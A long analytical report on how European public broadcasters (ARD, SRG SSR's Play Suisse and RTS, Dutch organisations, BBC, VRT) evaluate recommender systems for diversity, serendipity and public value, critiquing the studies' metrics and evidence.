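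Before the live test, ARD evaluated the models offline, training them on the earlier 80% of the data and checking their top ten recommendations against the later 20%. Precision is the share of the ten that the user later watched, and recall is the share of what the user later watched that appeared among the ten. MAP (mean average precision), like NDCG, gives more credit for hits near the top of the list.

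| Model | NDCG | Precision | Recall | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.094 | 0.048 | 0.112 | 0.060 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.121 | 0.062 |
| Autoencoder | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.122 | 0.064 |

The autoencoder came first and the nearest-neighbour model last on all four measures, though the autoencoder's lead on NDCG was only about 5%. ARD concluded that the autoencoder might be a good choice for the platform. The three models ranked in a different order in the live test. The playback rate in the table is the average share of a programme's length that people watched after starting it.

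| Group | Click-through rate | Playback rate | Coverage | Diversity | Popularity bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100.0% | 0.71 | 44.5% |
| Editorial list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Autoencoder | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
| Matrix factorization | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |

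Every personalised model got about three times as many clicks per recommendation as the editorial list, a statistically significant difference. Click rates did not differ significantly among the three models, so the gap between 3.87% and 3.60% could be due to chance. The nearest-neighbour model had a significantly higher playback rate than every other group, but its lead over the other two models was modest. Hauck and colleagues report significance tests only for clicks and playback, so it is unclear whether the smaller gaps in the last three columns are statistically significant.

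The playback rate is also an imperfect measure of engagement because people finish a five-minute clip more often than a two-hour film. A model that recommends shorter programmes can therefore score higher without anyone watching for longer. The study reports neither programme lengths nor total viewing time, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

Hauck and colleagues conclude that the nearest-neighbour model achieved a "remarkable synergy" between engagement, public value and low computing requirements. Training it took 14 minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with 47 minutes for matrix factorization and almost four hours for the autoencoder on a graphics processor. They infer a smaller carbon footprint from these times rather than from measured power use. The public value claim holds for two of the three metrics. The model had the highest coverage and the lowest popularity bias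 of the personalised models, but the lowest diversity of all five groups. Hauck and colleagues note that the personalised models' diversity scores were very close and that such scores generally vary little in practice.

The offline results had favoured a different model from the live test, so Hauck and colleagues call for offline measures that better predict live success. They published a data set of Mediathek usage to help other researchers find such measures. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) argues that public broadcasters are well placed to publish such data, since they have varied catalogues and several already run recommenders, but that European law can do little to make them publish because their regulation is mainly a national matter.

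### Random selection wins on the metrics

ARD wants high coverage, high diversity and low popularity bias. Random selection scored best on all three. The editors' own list scored worst on coverage and popularity bias, and second best on diversity.

ARD doesn't combine its metrics into one score, but anyone who wanted to use them as a ranking objective would have to. The simplest way is to add them up, with popularity bias subtracted from one so that higher is always better:

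public value score = coverage + diversity + (1 − popularity bias)

| Group | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 + 0.71 + 0.555 | 2.27 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.786 + 0.59 + 0.206 | 1.58 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.704 + 0.62 + 0.192 | 1.52 |
| Autoencoder | 0.744 + 0.60 + 0.158 | 1.50 |
| Editorial list | 0.036 + 0.64 + 0.02 | 0.70 |

Random selection scores best on every part of the sum, so it would still win with any other positive weights. A system built to maximise this score would drift towards random lists. This is a simple case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

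A minimum click rate would change which group ranks first. If ARD required at least 1%, random selection would just miss it, and the nearest-neighbour model would have the highest score of the four remaining groups. It would stay first for any minimum up to its own click rate of 3.87%, above which no group would qualify. With a minimum between 3.60% and 3.87%, it would be the only group left, but the difference in clicks behind that result could be due to chance.

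This works well for choosing among five finished systems, but less well as an instruction to an optimizer, which could also mix them. Suppose the minimum is 3%, and the system fills a quarter of the places at random and the rest with the nearest-neighbour model's picks. If click rates stay as they were in the test, the mixture gets 0.75 × 3.87% + 0.25 × 0.95% = 3.14%, which is above the minimum. Popularity bias falls to about 71%. Coverage should reach 100%, since ARD's random group covered the whole catalogue with fewer random picks than this mixture would make with the nearest-neighbour group's traffic. Even if diversity stays at 0.59, the score rises from 1.58 to 1.88. The system would keep adding random programmes until the click rate hit the minimum, although nobody had decided that a quarter of the list should be random.

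Hauck and colleagues don't treat random selection as a candidate. They say it is highly diverse by design and marks an upper bound for any system that doesn't pursue diversity alone. They also say the editors' list is popular by design, because editors choose highlights to suit a large part of the audience. Both explanations are reasonable, but the second raises a problem for ARD's metric, which penalizes popularity wherever it occurs. If a shared set of highlights helps to provide the common forum that universality requires, then a popularity bias of 98% is not a fault in that list.

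### What limits the comparison

The editorial list did badly partly because of how the test used it. Editors normally update their selections, but this list stayed the same for two weeks, and users saw random subsets of it. Someone who opened the app every day would have kept seeing the same titles, minus any they had already watched. The Mediathek also has editorial recommendations outside this list, so some users may have passed over the same highlights elsewhere on the page. The 1.20% click rate is therefore for a fixed list of highlights, and ARD's editors might well have done better with one they updated daily.

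Unequal traffic does not explain random selection's lead in coverage. A group of 33,000 users has many more places to fill than a group of 5,500, so it can cover more of the catalogue. But the random group covered everything despite being small, and the editorial list could never cover more than its own length, however many people saw it. If the personalised groups had been as small as the other two, their coverage would probably have been lower and random selection's lead larger. The small groups do make the click rate estimates less precise, and the difference in click rate between random and editorial recommendations was not significant.

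The popularity metric is the share of recommendations that go to the 2% most popular programmes. A random draw from everything on the platform would score about 2%, but ARD's random list scored 44.5%. Hauck and colleagues explain that the programmes available for recommendation are a comparatively popular part of the whole catalogue. The nearest-neighbour model's 79.4% should therefore be compared with 44.5%, which is roughly what a system scores if it treats every recommendable programme alike, rather than with 2%. The metric also treats a programme that just misses the top 2% the same as one that almost nobody has watched, so a system could get a perfect score of 0% by recommending only moderately popular programmes.

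The business rules affect all the results. They make the comparison fairer, because every group had to meet the same conditions, but they also mean that the "random" recommendations came from a pool ARD had already filtered, partly through its editors' judgement. The rule that a series must start with its first episode prevents recommendations that would annoy people, but none of the three metrics captures this benefit. Removing the rule might even raise some scores, for instance by adding many little-watched later episodes to the pool.

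All the participants had also logged in, so the test left out people without an account, whom ZDF takes care to serve. The models would have less history on these people, so the advantage of personalisation would probably be smaller for them.

### Does the diversity score match what people see?

Hauck and colleagues define diversity as the average pairwise cosine similarity of the programmes' metadata embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, here the description of a programme. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same direction. A high score therefore means that the programmes are alike, but Hauck and colleagues treat higher scores as more diverse and call the random list's 0.71 the upper bound.

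ARD most likely calculated a difference, such as one minus the similarity, and described it loosely. Programmes picked at random from a broad catalogue should differ more than those picked for one person's taste. An earlier ARD data set also supports this explanation. In *Effects of Human-curated Content on Diversity in PSM* (2023), Hauck, Manzoor and Pagel measured how similar film plots were within rows that editors had put together, and found an average of about 0.22. If the 2025 scores of 0.59 to 0.71 are one minus the similarity, the similarities range from 0.29 to 0.41, which is closer to the 2023 average. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different material.

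If the definition were literally correct, the nearest-neighbour lists would be the most varied of the five and the random lists the least. With diversity calculated as one minus the similarity, random selection would still have the highest overall score, about 1.8 against 1.4 for the nearest-neighbour model. The conclusion about the simplest model would then be stronger, since it would beat the other models on every public value metric.

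The 2023 study also shows how the choice of labels affects a diversity score. Its data, which ARD released publicly, cover one week in January 2023 and include 340 films in 20 rows, 294,001 users and almost 43 million views of items in the rows. In the row "Movies for the whole family", the films had a similarity of 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 when measured by the editors' genre labels, but 0.05 when measured by the regional broadcasters' keywords. Editors had labelled films by the theme that put them in the row, while the broadcasters used their own keyword systems.

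Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022) tested whether scores of this type match people's sense of variety in *Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations*. They ran four online studies with 531 reliable participants, each of whom saw three lists of seven films or seven recipes and rated how diverse each list was. The lists differed in intra-list similarity, which the researchers calculated in two ways.

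| Items | Basis of the similarity score | Participants | Did ratings differ as the score predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Patterns in users' ratings | 223 | Yes |
| Recipes | Patterns in users' ratings | 195 | No |
| Films | Genres | 55 | No |
| Recipes | Ingredients and instructions | 58 | Yes |

Neither type of score worked for both films and recipes. The failure of genres is the most surprising, because participants named genre more often than anything else when asked how they had judged the films. But that study had only 55 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and the ratings did lean in the expected direction. Jesse and colleagues conclude that a score can be a good proxy for perceived diversity, but that its users must validate each version for its own purpose. They also mention an earlier study in which similarity scores matched people's judgements much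 less well for news than for films or recipes, which is a warning for a platform that also carries news.

Their film study is relevant to ARD's point that diversity scores vary little. Participants noticed no difference between lists with similarities of 0.37 and 0.41, but they rated a list with 0.46 much less diverse than the one with 0.41 (3.17 out of 5, compared with 4.12). A gap of about 0.05 can therefore be very noticeable or not noticeable at all. ARD calculates its scores differently, so the numbers alone can't establish whether viewers could see the 0.05 difference between the editorial list and the nearest-neighbour model.

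Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024) later reported less encouraging results in *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems*. They generated lists of eight films or books with a procedure that traded predicted relevance for diversity at nine different strengths, then asked 216 people to arrange lists from least to most diverse. The strength correlated with people's judgements at only about 0.3. The researchers also compared pairs of lists on seven measures, six of diversity and one of how low the predicted relevance was. Even when all seven agreed on which list was more diverse, people disagreed with them in 28% of pairs.

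In this test, Dokoupil and colleagues also found that people tended to see lists with lower predicted relevance as more diverse, so a random list may seem varied partly because so little of it appeals. When they asked participants what diverse recommendations meant to them, 59% chose a very mixed selection, but 33% chose items very different from what they had consumed so far. The second definition is close to what ZDF calls serendipity. ARD's diversity score can't capture it because the score compares the programmes in a list only with each other.

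### The mix of programmes that the remit asks for

Even a score that matched everyone's sense of variety would not account for the kinds of programme that German law requires. In *Let Me Entertain You*, de Zoeten, Hauck and colleagues (2025) sorted the videos on one of Germany's largest public platforms, which they do not name, into the categories of the remit. They used 2022 data and left out the advice category, which made up less than 1% of clicks and recommendations.

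| Share of | Education | Information | Culture | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available videos | 24% | 42% | 16% | 18% |
| Editors' recommendations | 16% | 6% | 8% | 69% |
| Personalised recommendations | 43% | 3% | 6% | 47% |

De Zoeten and colleagues call recommendations unbiased if their mix matches that of the catalogue. By this standard, editors favoured entertainment more strongly than the algorithms did, and the researchers recommend testing more algorithmic recommendations. But random selection would score best here too, since on average it reproduces the catalogue's mix. That mix also depends on whether one counts videos or running time. Entertainment made up 18% of the videos but 31% of their total length, because news clips are short and films are long. News also goes out of date quickly, so a rule like ARD's 48-hour limit would justifiably reduce the share of information.

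The gap for culture is harder to explain away. Culture accounted for 4% of clicks on editors' recommendations and 8% of clicks on personalised ones, but 18% of clicks from search. Some viewers were evidently looking for cultural programmes that the page didn't offer them. ARD's three metrics wouldn't reveal this, because none of them takes a programme's category into account.

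## Swiss public broadcasting: serendipity at Play Suisse and user needs at RTS

Switzerland has four national languages, and people who speak one of them can easily miss a programme made in another. In 2020 SRG SSR, the national public broadcaster, launched Play Suisse, which streams its own films, series and documentaries in the original version, with subtitles or dubbing in the national languages. The service's main objective is to promote this heritage beyond regional and linguistic borders, according to *Personalized Recommendation*, HES-SO Valais-Wallis' description of its project with the broadcaster. Serendipity serves that objective when, for example, a viewer in Geneva happens on a Romansh documentary and enjoys it. Serendipity therefore has a clearer purpose here than at ZDF, whose remit has no phrase that matches its serendipity metric.

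The project ran from 2021 to 2023 and aimed to show that a broadcaster can personalise recommendations without trapping people in information bubbles. Manzo, Pannatier and colleagues (2023) describe the resulting recommender in *Serendipity and Diversity Boosting for Personalized Streaming Media Recommendation*. They follow a common research definition of a serendipitous item as relevant, novel and unexpected, and they treat cultural diversity as one of the main sources of serendipity.

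### Estimating tastes and languages from viewing records

The data came from 2021 and covered 1,855 programmes and more than 3.6 million viewing records. The records contained no personal information, for privacy reasons, and no ratings, so Manzo and colleagues had to estimate both what viewers liked and which language they spoke.

They estimated liking from the share of a programme that a person watched, assuming that people who finish something probably liked it. Like ARD's playback rate, this measure favours short programmes. It also counts a film left playing with nobody watching as a success.

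The researchers took a viewer's main language to be the language of the subtitles, or of the programme if the viewer watched without subtitles. This rule is sensible for most people but fails for some of those who matter most to the service. It would classify a German speaker in Bern who watches French films without subtitles as a French speaker, and the system might then offer her German programmes as a cultural discovery.

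### Recommending what a neighbouring group liked

The recommender combines content-based, collaborative and cluster-based filtering. Cluster-based filtering groups users by taste, finds the group whose tastes are closest to the user's, and recommends what its members liked. Another module weights the three methods, and a filter picks the top suggestions.

Manzo and colleagues compare the first two methods to show why they wanted the third. For one example user, the content-based list stayed within categories the person already liked, such as comedy and drama, and contained moderately popular programmes, with an average popularity rank of about 337. The collaborative list drew on a much wider range of categories, but its programmes were very popular, with an average rank of 46.

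Recommending what a neighbouring cluster liked is meant to give users something new that they will probably still like, because the two groups have similar tastes. How culturally new the recommendations are depends on how the engineers measure the distance between clusters. Suppose a group of German-speaking nature fans has weights of 0.9 for nature, 0.1 for crime, 0.9 for German and 0.1 for French. A second German-speaking group has weights of 0.7 for nature and 0.3 for crime. A French-speaking group has the same genre weights as the first group, but its language weights are reversed. The nature fans are 0.28 away from the other German speakers and 1.13 away from the French speakers, so the system recommends what the other German speakers liked. If the engineers leave language out of the calculation, the distance to the French speakers drops to zero, and the system recommends what they liked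 instead.

Manzo and colleagues kept language as a programme feature but don't state how it affects this distance. They also don't report how many recommendations came from another language region, which would have been the most direct measure of the service's cultural aim.

### How good is the evidence for a low risk of dislike?

Manzo and colleagues conclude that users in the same cluster have "a high level of serendipity", by which they mean that these users are more likely to discover new content with a low risk of disliking it. They list serendipity among their metrics but give no formula or score for it, and instead report rating errors and coverage.

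The rating error is the gap between the predicted and the estimated rating. The researchers tried five ways of turning dislike, neutral and like into numbers. They judged the scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 best overall because it had the lowest average error, 0.57. But always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. The scales also have different widths. The scale of −1, 1 and 2 is three units wide, so its average error of 0.71 is much smaller relative to its width. For the heaviest use, 500 views, the average error on the 0-to-1 scale was 10.32, so the predictions fell far outside that range.

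Manzo and colleagues report a root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, of 0.40 for the combined methods. They take this as evidence that recommending programmes from one cluster to another is highly effective, but they don't say which scale they used. On a 0-to-1 scale, always predicting 0.5 would do at most 0.1 worse. On a 1-to-3 scale, 0.40 would be a much better result.

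The coverage figures are easier to interpret. Coverage here is the share of programmes that a method can output, and catalogue coverage is the share that can reach a user in practice.

| Method | Coverage | Catalogue coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.98% | 20.05% |
| Most popular | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| Collaborative | 83.07% | 19.72% |
| Content-based | 60.35% | 8.85% |
| Cluster-based | 20.68% | 10.17% |

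Collaborative filtering came close to random selection on both measures. The cluster-based method, which was meant to bring about cultural exchange, could recommend only a fifth of the catalogue. Its catalogue coverage was slightly higher than that of content-based filtering, but about half that of collaborative filtering.

None of these numbers measures the risk that viewers will dislike something new, because the ratings come from programmes people had already chosen to watch. Suppose 20 of a cluster's 1,000 members watch a film that is popular in the neighbouring cluster, and 16 finish it. The risk seems to be only 20%, but those 20 picked the film themselves, perhaps because they like the director, and the other 980 might have switched it off after five minutes. To measure the risk, Play Suisse would have to show such films to randomly chosen members of the cluster and see what they do.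 The study used only recorded data, and Manzo and colleagues leave user feedback to future work.

The conclusion also doesn't match the method, because it concerns people in the same cluster while the method looks for discoveries in a neighbouring one. The risk should be lowest inside a person's own cluster, but so should the chance of finding anything unfamiliar. The study doesn't measure where the best balance lies, which is the main thing an operator would need to know.

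Researchers do have ways to calculate serendipity from such data. *Improving Recommendation System Serendipity Through Lexicase Selection* (2023) sorts items into clusters and counts a cluster as relevant if the user rated something in it highly, or if it lies near such a cluster. The score is

serendipity = relevant clusters that appear in the list / min(relevant clusters, length of the list)

If eight clusters are relevant to a user and a list of ten programmes includes four of them, the score is 4/8. A programme from outside the eight adds nothing to the score. ZDF's metric does almost the opposite, because it counts only programmes outside a person's known interests. An opera recommended to a lifelong viewer of crime programmes would therefore count as serendipitous at ZDF and probably as irrelevant here, whether or not the viewer enjoyed it.

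### RTS: asking why people come

RTS, the French-language part of SRG SSR, was a partner in the Play Suisse project. Its film recommender for curators learns from professional choices. By contrast, *Balancing Personalization and Public Values* (Finarelli, Rochel, Evéquoz and Rizzo, 2025), which describes a 2023 case study on news at RTS, proposes modelling people by their needs, such as civic awareness or filling a gap in their information, rather than by engagement metrics.

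This would change what counts as a good result. Someone who wants to know when a new law takes effect may find the answer in 30 seconds and leave. Such a visit fully meets their need but scores poorly on viewing time.

The case study developed three scenarios for nudging, which means presenting choices in a way that makes people more likely to pick one without removing the others. The scenarios drew on community detection, which looks for groups in a network, such as readers linked by stories they have in common, and on needs-based clustering, which groups people by why they seem to visit. Finarelli and colleagues also set out a framework for judging whether such nudges are legitimate. It requires them to serve the broadcaster's public duties and guide users ethically, and says the people affected should take part in the design so that it limits wider risks.

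The scenarios and the framework are designs. The study's abstract mentions no recommender in use at RTS and no test of the scenarios on the broadcaster's audience. A needs-based system would also depend on richer user profiles, which the abstract describes as a requirement rather than something already built.

It would be hard to find out why people read an article. Suppose two people each spend four minutes on one about a pension referendum. One is voting on Sunday and needs the arguments of both sides, while the other is about to retire and wants to know what she will receive. Their usage data are identical. A system could guess each person's need from what else they read, but that would be another estimate based on clicks. RTS could ask people instead, though probably only a minority would answer.

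Civic awareness is an especially difficult need to serve because the people who most lack it may never show any sign of wanting it. A system that served only the needs it detected would not recommend political news to someone who avoids it. The remit gives RTS a reason to recommend it anyway, but RTS would then be acting on a need it had attributed to that person, which is why the legitimacy of the nudge matters so much.

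### What people report about surprising finds

The most direct way to learn whether a find was serendipitous is to ask the person who made it. In *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback*, Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues (2018) surveyed 475 users of MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations. They asked each person about up to five films that the person had recently rated at least 3.5 out of 5, choosing the least popular ones because people would have been less likely to hear of them elsewhere. This gave 2,146 answers.

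The researchers avoided the word "serendipity" because it had confused people in an earlier study. Instead, they asked users to agree or disagree with statements. Two statements covered novelty, one about first hearing of the film from MovieLens and the other about MovieLens influencing the decision to watch it. Four others each covered a kind of unexpectedness, and pairing each of these with each novelty statement gave eight definitions of serendipity. Between 63 and 181 films qualified, depending on the definition, and 302 films, or 14%, met at least one.

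The table shows how each kind of unexpectedness affected the odds that users agreed more strongly that a film had broadened their preferences or that they were glad to have watched it. A value of 2 means the odds doubled.

| Why the film was unexpected | Broadened preferences | Glad to have watched it |
|---|---|---|
| Would not normally have discovered it alone | 8.3 | no significant effect |
| Different from films usually watched | 6.5 | no significant effect |
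| Surprised that MovieLens picked it | 3.0 | no significant effect |
| Had not expected to enjoy it | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Hard-to-find films did the most to widen people's tastes, while films that people hadn't expected to enjoy widened them least and satisfied them less. Serendipitous films broadened preferences more than other films did under seven of the eight definitions, but satisfaction did not change significantly under any of them. This supports the Play Suisse aim quite well, because a broadcaster with a cultural duty cares about broadening even when satisfaction stays the same. However, the result covers only films that people had chosen and liked, and it relies on their memory. Other qualities of the films could also explain the broadening.

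Kotkov and colleagues then tested whether usage data could identify the serendipitous films, under the six definitions that left out films people hadn't expected to enjoy. Their best model used the film's predicted rating, its popularity and two measures of its similarity to the user's past films. Given one serendipitous film and one other film, it would rank the serendipitous one higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predicted rating alone reached 61%, so popularity and similarity to past films, from which designers build most serendipity metrics, added very little. This weakens the case for those metrics, but it also means that an ordinary recommender that aims for accuracy may already turn up many serendipitous films.

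In *What Is Serendipity?*, Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025) offer a reason why similarity works so poorly. They interviewed 17 people in Belgium about discoveries on services such as Spotify, Netflix and Instagram, and found that a serendipitous find has to be fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. Each quality can take several forms. For example, a find can be refreshing because it differs from a person's usual choices, is new within a favourite genre or revives a forgotten interest. One participant discovered a new wave band from Belarus through Spotify, became absorbed in the genre with his friends and now attends a festival every year. The music suited his existing taste, so a metric like ZDF's would probably have scored the recommendation at zero.

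Strength in one of the three qualities also can't make up for the lack of another, so adding up their scores is misleading. A film that scores 0.9 for being fortuitous, 0.9 for being refreshing and 0 for being enriching totals 1.8. That is higher than the 1.5 of a film that scores 0.5 on all three, although the first film didn't enrich the viewer at all. Binst and colleagues suggest a minimum score for each quality instead. They don't think usage data can supply the scores, at least at first, so they plan to use a questionnaire as the ground truth. Researchers could then check metrics calculated from logs against it.

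The 17 interviews reveal effects of recommendations that viewing logs miss, though they can't show how common each kind of find is, and participants mostly talked about large international platforms. Play Suisse's data record what people watched, so they leave out recommendations that people scrolled past without noticing and those they noticed but disliked on sight. They also leave out later effects. One participant became a vegetarian after coming across a Netflix documentary about twins with different diets, but Netflix's records would look much the same as for any other finished documentary.

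Asking people about serendipity doesn't have to take much effort. In *RecField* (2026), a study of a film browser that arranges titles in a space, 57 participants picked favourite films and rated how serendipitous they were. The group that had recommendations gave higher ratings than the group without. Play Suisse could run a similar comparison, asking viewers in each language region whether they were glad to have found a film. Three months later, it could also check whether viewers who got cross-border recommendations were watching more programmes from other regions than a control group.

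### Can a system predict a surprise?

A recommender can only suggest a welcome surprise if it has some reason to expect that the person will like it. If that reason is the person's own history, the person may expect the suggestion too. One participant in the interviews by Binst and colleagues said that LinkedIn showed him interesting posts from his field that he hadn't searched for, but that he more or less knew they would come and wouldn't have missed them.

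Surprise depends on what the viewer expects, however, and a system can have information that the viewer lacks. Suppose a system estimates from the records of similar viewers that a woman in Zurich has a 70% chance of enjoying a film from Ticino, the Italian-speaking region, while she would guess 20% from the title and picture. The film could still surprise her, even though the system was fairly sure she would like it. This fits the finding by Kotkov and colleagues that the most valuable films were those that people wouldn't have discovered alone.

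The gap shrinks if the system keeps succeeding. After ten good films from the same row, she may put her chance of enjoying the next one at 60%, which leaves a gap of only 10 points. A metric like ZDF's would also fall, because films from Ticino would by then be among her known interests. Play Suisse could restore the surprise by recommending something stranger, but she would be more likely to dislike it.

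SRG SSR set out to carry its programmes across Switzerland's language borders, and a woman in Zurich who regularly watches films from Ticino, and expects to like them, is the result it hoped for. Play Suisse has no reason to steer her away from these films just because they no longer surprise her, but it would have to if it made serendipity its ranking objective.

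## Dutch public media: what diversity means, and a metric that allows several meanings

Play Suisse has one clear reason to show people unfamiliar programmes, but many public media organisations that promise diverse recommendations have several, and their staff differ about them. For *Diversity of What?* (2024), Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues interviewed twelve people between December 2022 and March 2023 at three Dutch public organisations that were developing or considering a recommender: six at a broadcaster, four at a library and two at a news organisation. To protect the interviewees, the researchers do not name them or their employers.

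### Five items out of fifteen

Each interviewee played the part of a recommender. The researchers showed them fifteen items of the kind the organisation offers, with the title, summary and picture that a user would see, and asked for a diverse selection of five. Interviewees thought aloud while they chose. The researchers deliberately left the instructions vague, didn't describe the user, and treated requests for clarification as clues to what the interviewee considered relevant. They were more interested in the reasons for taking or rejecting an item than in the final five.

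Those reasons depended partly on what each organisation wanted. The news organisation wants to reach as many people as possible and keep them well informed, and it has not explicitly built diversity into its recommender. Editors deal with diversity earlier, when they decide which events to cover, who reports on them and which perspectives an article includes. But unless each article is balanced, the recommender can still show a reader only one side, as in ZDF's example of the two tax documentaries.

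The library wants to attract more readers and get people to read more. It also wants to make up for its catalogue's bias towards books by white American men. The broadcaster is an umbrella organisation for several smaller broadcasters, each representing a section of Dutch society. It wants viewers to recognise themselves in its programmes and to understand people unlike themselves. These two goals call for opposite recommendations, because viewers recognise themselves in what they already know.

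Interviewees considered features of the items, such as topic, genre, location, difficulty and popularity. They also considered the age, religion, cultural background or viewpoint of the people who made the items, appeared in them or would use them. Some took account of the outside world, including current events and the balance of power in society. All twelve mentioned topic, eleven mentioned genre and ten mentioned viewpoint. They then used various tactics to select items based on these aspects.

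| Tactic | Example from the interviews | Interviewees who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the items differ from each other | Balance entertainment and information | 11 |
| Match the user | Help readers recognise themselves in a book's characters | 10 |
| Depart from what the user knows | Broaden the user's horizons | 6 |
| Reflect or counter the world outside | Show parties in proportion to their place in government, or favour outsiders | 6 |
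| Choose items that are diverse in themselves | Pick a political programme with guests from most major parties | 5 |

Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn against reading such counts as a ranking, because the fifteen items influenced what people mentioned and some people simply talked more than others. The counts do show how colleagues differed. Of the six people at the broadcaster, three mentioned both matching users and departing from what they know, one mentioned only the first, one only the second, and one neither. One thought popular programmes were probably what people were looking for and belonged in the list, while another saw no need to promote them because they would appear on the website anyway. At the library, some were content if people read only comics and manga, and others wanted to steer them towards more demanding literature.

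Two colleagues at a broadcaster could both say they had made a viewer's recommendations more diverse and mean different things. If she watches only programmes about farming, one might add a little-known series about shepherds to make her feel at home, and the other might add a documentary about a city mosque to broaden her view. One broadcaster interviewee described this confusion, saying that colleagues tended to mix up diversity and pluralism. To this interviewee, diversity meant that people don't all get the same recommendations, and pluralism meant seeing a topic from different perspectives.

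Interviewees sometimes wanted less variety. A library interviewee wanted books that fit the time a reader has, and the news organisation wanted only articles of a certain quality. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest holding one aspect constant and varying another, for example by recommending different opinions on a single topic. They also point out that people often asked for lists that were "diverse enough", which a system can only provide if somebody has defined how much is enough.

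The broadcaster's recommender already balanced personal relevance with a "public value score". This score came from a daily survey that asked viewers, for example, whether programmes they had recently watched included certain population groups or several perspectives. But each programme is scored separately, so the score can't detect repetition across a list. A list of five talk shows with the same five guests could score highly.

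### Is a standard definition possible?

Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that a standard definition of diversity for recommenders is unlikely. They suggest that diversity may be an "essentially contested concept", the philosopher Walter Bryce Gallie's term for an idea whose meaning people are unlikely to agree on. They recommend that each organisation work out its own definition case by case and explain it clearly. They offer their list of goals, aspects and tactics as a shared vocabulary for doing so.

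The interviews only partly support this. Vague instructions are bound to produce varied answers, and some of the differences may come from organisations that hadn't yet decided what they wanted. The differences inside the broadcaster are better evidence, because its staff share a mission. Nine of the twelve interviewees were men and eleven were white, so a more varied group might have differed even more.

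An older argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on interviews. The Dutch media scholar Jan van Cuilenburg, whom the researchers cite, distinguished between media that reflect society in proportion and media that give all people and ideas equal attention. If 80% of the public holds one view and 20% another, the first approach gives the views 80% and 20% of the attention, and the second gives them 50% each. A broadcaster can't do both, so it has to choose, however good its data about public opinion.

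### Why broadcasters keep diversity with their editors

Other broadcasters have often avoided that choice. Sørensen (2019), in *Public Service Media, Diversity and Algorithmic Recommendation*, analysed 25 interviews with developers, data scientists and project leaders, conducted between December 2016 and April 2019. The main analysis covers nine broadcasters in eight countries. Interviewees were generally reluctant to regulate diversity by algorithm, and most thought the catalogue as a whole already provided it. One broadcaster's system did follow two items of the same genre with two from other genres, such as a documentary and a news programme after two dramas. The interviewee called this rule "simplistic", because a change of genre may not bring a change of perspective. Another interviewee wondered whether the broadcaster needed a system to ensure that people watched different parties'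 videos before an election.

Official definitions of diversity were usually missing, so the staff who configured the systems had to decide for themselves. Sørensen thinks the vagueness was useful because politicians, editors and audiences understand diversity differently, and editors could move between these ideas without an open conflict. They could no longer do this with a number, because anyone who disliked the definition behind it could attack that definition. Sørensen and Jan-Hinrik Schmidt suggested in 2016 that diversity as a mathematical quantity may differ from the diversity of viewpoints that editors and policymakers have in mind. Jockum Hildén, whom the Dutch researchers cite, has written about a related conflict between the duty to offer diverse content and a technology that companies mainly use to increase consumption.

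For *Public service algorithms*, Iordache, Martin and Johnson (2025) interviewed 16 staff at the BBC and VRT in 2024, five years after Sørensen's last interviews. They found more willingness to use algorithms than Sørensen had, but little willingness to let them decide. VRT's contract with the Flemish government requires a recommender that broadens people's tastes. VRT tracks this with a "taste score" from 0 to 100. Like VRT's entropy measure, the score rises when people spread their viewing more evenly, in this case over six content categories. According to the Flemish media regulator, it doubled between September and December 2022 among users whose score had started low.

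Part of that rise could be chance, because people selected for an unusually low score tend to move closer to the average next time. The regulator also found that editors' choices had contributed. The manager of VRT MAX, the streaming service, ruled out relying entirely on algorithms, because they don't always account for which stories VRT wants to bring to the public's attention. One of VRT's market researchers called the duty to broaden people's tastes an obstacle to a strongly performing algorithm.

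The BBC has no such legal requirement. Its Chief Product Officer wanted the algorithm to learn what people like first, then broaden their viewing once the BBC had "earned our place" with them. Iordache and colleagues note that BBC staff often described this as a conflict between two parts of the remit, universality and diversity. Such a conflict is harder to settle than one between duty and profit, because a broadcaster can't dismiss either side as merely commercial. In 2019 and in 2024, editors kept control through business rules and by deciding where on the page algorithms could operate.

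### Four ideas of what diversity is for

A broadcaster that does want to choose can start from the purpose of diversity. In 2019 Natali Helberger, a media law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, asked what a news recommender should do under each of four theories of democracy. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues, 2020), which Helberger co-wrote, turns her models into measurements. It summarises the models as follows.

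- **Liberal.** Citizens know best what they need, so the recommender should match their interests, preferred style and level of difficulty. It should inform them about major issues, above all at election time. Otherwise, a diet of cat videos is acceptable if it is what they freely choose.
- **Participatory.** Citizens have an active part to play in the community. Everyone should see the same topics, though not necessarily the same articles. The articles should suit each reader's abilities, give the main political views space in proportion, and encourage people to take part.
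- **Deliberative.** Citizens form their opinions by weighing arguments, including ones they dislike. The recommender should concentrate on the main public debates, give competing views equal space and favour a calm tone.
- **Critical.** Calm, balanced debate can hide inequality. The recommender should bring forward marginalised people and ideas, and it should have room for anger and provocation.

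Suppose a newsroom has just published articles about a cup final and about a housing bill in parliament. Eva mostly reads about football and prefers short texts. Each model would pick different articles for her.

| Model | Three articles for Eva |
|---|---|
| Liberal | Match report; transfer news; profile of the winning coach |
| Participatory | The housing bill in two minutes; what the largest parties want; how to speak at Thursday's public hearing |
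| Deliberative | The case for the bill; the case against it; what is known about rent controls |
| Critical | A homeless man's year in shelters; a migrant family's fight with their landlord; tenants who say parliament has forgotten them |

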